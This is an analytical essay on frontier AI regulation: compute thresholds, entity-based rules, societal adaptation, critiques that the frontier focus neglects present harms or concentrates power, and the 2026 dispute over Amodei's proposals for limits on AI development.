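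Two American states have also passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, follows California's approach closely but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Both laws resemble the 2023 proposals for giving regulators more visibility into frontier AI development, but neither requires a licence.

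The federal government has moved closer to licensing without passing a licensing law. The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

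This differs greatly from the 2023 proposal, which put public standards first and treated licences as a last resort. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. Companies cannot easily prepare for a test they have not seen, and outsiders cannot judge whether it has much to do with safety.

### What a compute threshold misses

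Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. About five weeks after that, an equally capable model would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the original model was dangerous, the new one would be too, but neither threshold would cover it.

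Anderljung and colleagues recognised this problem in 2023 and suggested that the threshold could fall automatically as newer models did better on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with consumer prices.

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", later criticized fixed compute thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a 2024 critique quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified real challenges but misunderstood the thresholds' purpose and misdescribed existing laws. They agreed with her that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether regulators will use the threshold to choose which models to examine more closely or to decide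 which models are dangerous. Even using it only to choose models for closer examination does harm if everyone assumes that models below the threshold are safe.

A training-compute threshold can also miss improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and recalculating the total each time would be impractical. SB 53 and a recital in the EU's AI Act instead include fine-tuning in the total. But adding 1% will rarely bring a model above the threshold, even if fine-tuning makes it much more capable.

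A developer can also use more compute when the model is answering questions, which is called inference scaling. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher on GovAI's board, argued that the effects depend on where the extra compute goes. If companies use it mainly to serve customers, a model's training compute indicates much less about what it can do, and thresholds based on training compute could stop working. If they use it inside the laboratory to produce better training material, the effects are harder to predict and could include AI systems that help improve their successors.

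*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training-compute thresholds are still useful for initial screening, but that governments also need rules and technical checks for how companies run their models. Heim and Koessler took a similar position in 2024, except that they expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual.

### Too many models

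A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross the American and European thresholds by the end of 2028. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30–40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

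| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models each law covers may differ from these estimates. For example, some of the counted models will be available only in China, and Kumar and Manning did not count modified versions of existing models. Their database also includes only notable models, which probably makes the estimates too low. Even so, a regulator who planned for the two models above 10^26 in April 2025 could have dozens to oversee a few years later.

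Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but lowering it would add to the already growing number of models covered, which is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the workload manageable. But like any definition based on the state of the art, it would stop covering older models that are still dangerous, and it might never cover a distilled copy of a leading model.

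### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal avoids some of these problems by regulating companies. Under entity-based regulation, a law applies to a developer because of a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. They thought a single model's training compute was a poor guide to the dangers of frontier development, many of which depend on how the whole company works. A regulator might want to know how well a company guards its research secrets or how it uses unreleased models internally.

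This approach works better under inference scaling, because it covers a company that spends billions on AI however the company divides the money between training and running its models. It should also limit the number of regulated parties, since one company can release many models above a threshold.

Entity-based regulation can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A company that cheaply distils a competitor's model might have neither a large research budget nor a large training run. Entity-based regulation depends, even more than a compute threshold does, on the assumption that the worst dangers come from the richest developers. That is probably true when a capability first appears, but less so a year or two later.

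SB 53 combines the two approaches by applying its strictest duties only to developers with both a model above the compute threshold and high revenue. Revenue seems a worse test than research spending, because a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a very capable model while earning almost nothing. It would then have only the law's lighter duties.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

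All these rules try to control who builds powerful models or how they release them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that this will become harder as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. If regulators kept applying the rules to every model above a fixed level of capability, they would eventually have to supervise small businesses and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues considered impractical and undesirable.

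Their answer was to reduce the harm that a capability does once people have it. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords. Bernardi and colleagues distinguished three points at which society can step in:

- avoidance, which makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt, for instance by keeping staff contact details private
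- defence, which makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files
- remedy, which limits the damage afterwards, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful

Two of the five authors, Anderljung and Lennart Heim, had been among GovAI's main advocates of controls on frontier models. They presented adaptation as a complement to these controls. The two approaches work well together if restrictions on a new model give everyone else time to prepare. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, for example, gave defenders a head start.

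How much a delay helps depends on the threat. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, but it may take years to build up vaccine production or improve ventilation in public buildings. Adaptation therefore seems a weaker substitute for controls in biology than in cybersecurity.

### GovAI's wider range of research

In 2024 GovAI listed three core research areas: compute governance, risk management at frontier companies and frontier regulation. It listed four others as "emerging": AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), economics, international governance and technical governance. A year later, GovAI wrote that its research covered a wide range of topics "more so than in previous years", and put economics first in its list of examples. One project estimated that language models could directly affect 17% of the workforce's tasks at an average American company.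 Another found that AI tools raised productivity by 34–140% in most of the legal tasks it tested.

Frontier models nevertheless remained central to GovAI's work. Its research staff grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and the two teams it set up that year, on risk management and threat modelling, both deal mainly with frontier AI. GovAI seems to have added other subjects while keeping its main one, which is easier to do when spending nearly doubles in a year.

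Its training programmes grew even faster. The three-month fellowships took 24 people in 2023 and 36 in 2024. In the annual report, Garfinkel put the number for 2025 at 74, but the figure elsewhere in the report is 81. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, and some have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI may influence policy as much through these people as through its papers.

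For 2026, GovAI planned to study how companies can comply with the new laws in California, New York and the EU, and to publish analyses of how attackers could use AI against the electrical grid or to create new computer worms. It also wanted to start work on military and other state uses of AI, on the automation of AI research, and on society's resilience to AI's harms.

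## Does the focus neglect present harms or favour established companies?

### The people AI already harms

On 30 October 2023, two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems" (Cantwell-Corn 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They also said that the companies building these systems were trying to shape the rules.

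The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations with tens of millions of members. They worried about employers who let an algorithm decide whom to fire, lenders who profile applicants by identity or postcode, and police who rely on discredited crime-prediction systems. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* adds wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine housing discrimination.

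Most of these harms do not require a frontier model. A simple statistical program can score loan applicants unfairly, but a law that applies only to models above a compute threshold would not cover it. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) wants lawmakers to match each rule to a particular kind of system and harm, since a chatbot that talks to children has little in common with an algorithm that sets prices.

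Some critics also thought the future dangers were fanciful. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, called the risks on its agenda "mostly imaginary". That view became less plausible after Claude Mythos Preview broke into major operating systems and browsers. The sceptics have a better case on disinformation, another danger on the 2023 paper's list. When capable language models arrived, some people predicted that synthetic content alone would destroy democratic institutions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* calls that prediction premature.

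### The word "frontier"

The terms people use for AI can influence which problems governments take up, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review. In April 2023, for example, the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it explained the new name with a definition that was word for word the same as one GovAI researchers had published in July. The new name covered only foundation models that might be severely dangerous, rather than all of them.

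Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI". *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) objects to the metaphor because Americans used the idea of a frontier to excuse land grabs and exploitation, and AI companies could use it the same way.

Stilgoe complained that OpenAI had coined the term. A 2023 post on the blog Making Science Public cites earlier uses, including a March 2018 report in *China Daily*, where "frontier" meant advanced. The link to danger seems to have come later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, said the first proper definition he could find was in the July 2023 paper. So OpenAI probably did not invent the phrase, but some of its staff helped write the definition that the British government adopted.

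The "frontier" metaphor seems a smaller problem than the narrow focus. If everyone said "advanced AI" instead, the colonial associations would disappear, but officials would still focus on the same few models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, by someone who works in the field, recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced current models, but warns that AI governance should not deal only with those.

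### Did money and attention move?

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention, and they described frontier regulation as "one part of a broader policy portfolio". They also thought that versions of their safety standards could apply to current models.

But recommending a portfolio does not ensure that the rest of it gets funded. A critic can accept that the paper was fair to other problems and still think that funders, researchers and officials neglected those problems as they turned to frontier risks. Testing that claim requires evidence of what those groups did, beyond the paper's text.

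For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to high-risk uses and problems. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

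| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together, these topics made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. No paper in the behaviour category dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families were already suing Character.AI over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on making models behave as intended and testing them before release, while research on bias came mostly from universities.

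Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk. A company has little reason to publish evidence that could hurt it in court, and people worried about extinction tend to see the model itself as the source of danger.

The figures are stronger evidence that neglect exists than that a focus on frontier risk caused it. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet their share was only two percentage points higher than the companies'. The sample also leaves out think tanks such as GovAI and most research on older kinds of AI, which include many of the systems that score loans and predict crime. Strauss and colleagues cite "Frontier AI Regulation" among the notable examples of company research that does consider what happens after release.

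Showing that money moved from present harms to frontier risk would require comparing grants by topic before and after 2023. A fall in funding for work on discrimination, labour and consumer harms alongside a rise in funding for frontier risk would support the critics, especially if the same funders had switched. If the new money came from new donors, the other fields may have lost nothing. GovAI's spending tripled between 2023 and 2025, but its largest funder was already interested in extreme risks and might never have paid for a study of unfair loans.

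Crowding out is more plausible for official attention, because a summit has limited time. The letter is persuasive on this point, since hours spent on frontier models at a two-day meeting could not be spent on workplace surveillance. But the exclusion was only partial. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, attended both days as a civil society representative.

The evidence from legislation is mixed. The EU put its rules on high-risk uses and powerful general-purpose models in the same law. Concern about extinction did reach the people carrying out that law, but the rules on high-risk uses remained in place. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that Yoshua Bengio, an influential voice on existential risk, became chair of one of the working groups on the law's code of practice.

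PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that focuses on frontier developers and leaves out most businesses that use AI. Its narrow scope could be a sign that attention to frontier AI crowds out broader rules, but broader bills had already failed repeatedly, so it may only reflect what still seemed possible.

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argued that work on present harms mostly helps with future harms, and vice versa. Fear of catastrophe can bring attention and money to AI regulation from people who do not usually care about privacy or discrimination. Laws against present harms give legislators something to amend when new dangers appear. Testers who try to make a model produce toxic text also learn how easily people can manipulate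 it and how much dangerous information it contains.

This works well for a chatbot, which can both insult people and help them build weapons, but less well for a lender's scoring system, because testing frontier models doesn't show whether that system is fair. Tokson and colleagues also had in mind regulation that covers every stage from design to use, and a law limited to frontier developers would bring fewer of these benefits. Their hope that concern about one risk makes politicians more willing to consider others is plausible, but they gave no data for it.

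Better access to data would help with both kinds of harm. Strauss and colleagues proposed that companies share privacy-protected records of how people use their models. Approved academics would get limited samples, auditors would see more, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The same records could reveal both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a customer planning a cyberattack.

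### Why controlling models might concentrate power

The letter's signatories also complained that a handful of companies were gaining ever more power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this the centre of his criticism of the 2023 paper. The paper's authors thanked him for his feedback, and Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, developed a review that he had begun as a deliberate search for the proposal's weaknesses. It came out four days after the paper, and its argument runs as follows:

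1. A foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to do harm.
2. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People inside the company still have the full model. They can study and modify it, and use it to build a better one.
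4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, their advantage over everyone else keeps growing, and "everyone else" includes the governments that are supposed to regulate them.
5. Others who want this power will spend $100 million or so on a model of their own, steal one, or work their way into the organisations that have one. The rest of society falls behind, and such differences in power have often led to violence and subjugation.

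Howard was mainly worried about a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. He thought that if progress stalled, the rules would be unnecessary and might bring some regulatory capture, but people could live with that. His argument is therefore strongest in the same future that the 2023 paper was meant to address.

But the proposals would require less than Howard's first two steps suggest. Anderljung and colleagues sketched risk levels under which a developer could freely release a model with no severe risks. Anderljung and Korinek called the open release of models behind the frontier an important public good. They agreed with Howard that nobody can make an open-weight model reliably safe, and cited a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's models for less than $200. They concluded that companies should be very reluctant to release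 frontier models openly, while Howard thought that trying to secure the model was the wrong goal.

Companies also restrict access when no law requires it, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it kept the full GPT-4 to itself. Regulation adds to the concentration of power mainly when it stops someone from building a frontier model or releasing one openly.

Howard claims both that controls will fail because models are easy to copy and that controls will leave power with a few, and there is some tension between these claims. He answers that thieves, governments and rich companies would get copies while law-abiding people would not. The spread of distillation partly supports him. It has helped Chinese companies get closer to the leaders, but most of those Chinese companies are large organisations themselves.

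Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview created a mild version of the divide Howard feared. Everyone outside the chosen group waited about two months for a model of similar strength. That delay is tolerable if the chosen organisations use it to repair software that everybody relies on. A gap of several years would be much closer to what he described.

He also thought governments could enforce limits on training only by monitoring everyone's computers, because gamers could pool their graphics cards over the internet to train a model. If each card did 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second, a million of them would need about 39 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, plus the time lost sending data between homes, which could be very long. A project that has to recruit a million volunteers is also hard to hide, so a regulator could probably notice it without monitoring every computer.

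### Regulating use instead

Howard's alternative was use-based regulation, which governs what people do with AI instead of how developers build it. Anyone who used a model to cause harm would be liable, but the model's developer normally would not be unless it had been negligent. High-risk uses such as medicine would have their own rules. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in some cases, pass a safety check first. Governments would also secure equipment that an attacker might need, such as machines that print DNA. Developers would publish information about how they trained their models, like nutrition labels on food. He also wanted support for open models, so that far more people could find threats and defend against them.

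These rules would apply to the employers and lenders that worried the letter's signatories, and they would leave people free to build models. They would do less against someone who wants to cause a disaster, because the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a person who is prepared to start a pandemic, and no individual could pay for the damage. Anderljung and Korinek noted that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. They also welcomed standards for screening DNA orders, so both sides want safeguards on the equipment, but they disagree about whether that is enough.

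Howard argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But the developer is normally the first user. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Rules on how hospitals and banks use AI would not cover a model that only its developer uses. Lawmakers could count internal work as a use and regulate it, but that would require inspecting AI laboratories, as regulating development would.

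Use-based regulation can also be harder on small companies than frontier regulation. A start-up that sells recruitment software would have to follow the rules on hiring, but would never come near a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Frontier rules are therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants to spare small businesses, while Howard's approach makes more sense for someone who mainly fears that a few companies will control the technology.

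### Would subsidies and antitrust law help?

Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation could entrench established companies and that regulators could end up serving the industry. Their proposals offered some protection against both risks. The rules would apply only to the most resource-intensive projects, and people outside the industry would help write the standards and examine the models.

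Anderljung and Korinek addressed the market more explicitly, conceding that heavier burdens on frontier developers might concentrate it further. They wanted governments to subsidise smaller players, for instance through a national programme of research resources, and to use antitrust law against excessive market power.

These remedies deal better with weak competition than with Howard's main worry. Anderljung and Korinek expected the computing power alone for a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A programme that gave 100 research groups $1 million each would support plenty of useful work, but it would not produce a rival to OpenAI. Antitrust law can punish a company that abuses its position, but building the best model and keeping it private is not necessarily an abuse. Neither remedy lets outsiders see what insiders do with the full model.

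Regulating development as well as use addresses this problem better. If the law requires a company to let in outside experts, report its plans and protect whistleblowers, its staff can no longer use a very powerful model in complete secrecy. This still depends on a regulator who understands the technology and is independent of the industry. Anderljung and Korinek admitted that companies had far more expertise than governments, and Howard warned that officials without it would have to defer to the companies. All three wanted governments to gain more expertise. Until governments do, the industry could easily capture a licensing board, as Howard feared.

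Leaving frontier models unregulated would not disperse power either. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), delivered at the 2023 summit, attributed its concentration to the data, computing power, talent and capital that a few companies had accumulated. They had done so before any frontier law existed.

### The 2026 dispute over Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the second part of an essay calling for limits on frontier AI. He suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next. He also wanted the government to be able to block training and releases. This went further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, in which the company asked for the government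 to have the power to block or deter the deployment of very dangerous models and warned against heavy-handed regulation.

Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Rival companies were more receptive to the general idea. VandeHei and Allen reported that, on the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

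David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but that the many small custom models businesses use could not support those costs.

He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would create many such costs. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

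But these duties are for frontier developers. Whether they would cover a small custom model depends on how the law defines "frontier" and treats modified models, and a law can reserve its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, as California's does. Sacks's objection applies better to a new company trying to reach the frontier, although $20 million a year would add little to a training bill of hundreds of millions. Exempting small models also has risks. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise, with few safeguards left.

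The proposed 90-day wait and the power to block releases do not seem to favour the leading companies much. The wait would cause more delay than expense, and it would most affect the company with the strongest new model. A start-up without such a model would not have to wait. If foreign rivals can come close within weeks, 90 days is a long time for an American leader to hold back. The power to block releases could also hurt incumbents. In June, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models.

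Neither Anthropic's support for the rules nor Sacks's opposition shows whom they would benefit. Anthropic's leaders might back them because they fear a disaster, because they expect rivals to suffer more, or for both reasons, but the rules would have the same effects whatever the motive. It is more useful to ask who pays, who is exempt, whether new developers keep entering the market, and who chooses the evaluators. In its framework, Anthropic sensibly proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one, though somebody independent would still need to run it.

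The companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law gives more reason for suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Competitors may have a good reason to discuss safety, since each might slow down only if the others did. But agreeing to slow down can also mean agreeing not to compete, and Anderljung and Korinek had relied on antitrust law to restrain these same companies. A narrow exemption for safety talks, with officials present and a public record, would weaken that remedy less than a general exemption would.
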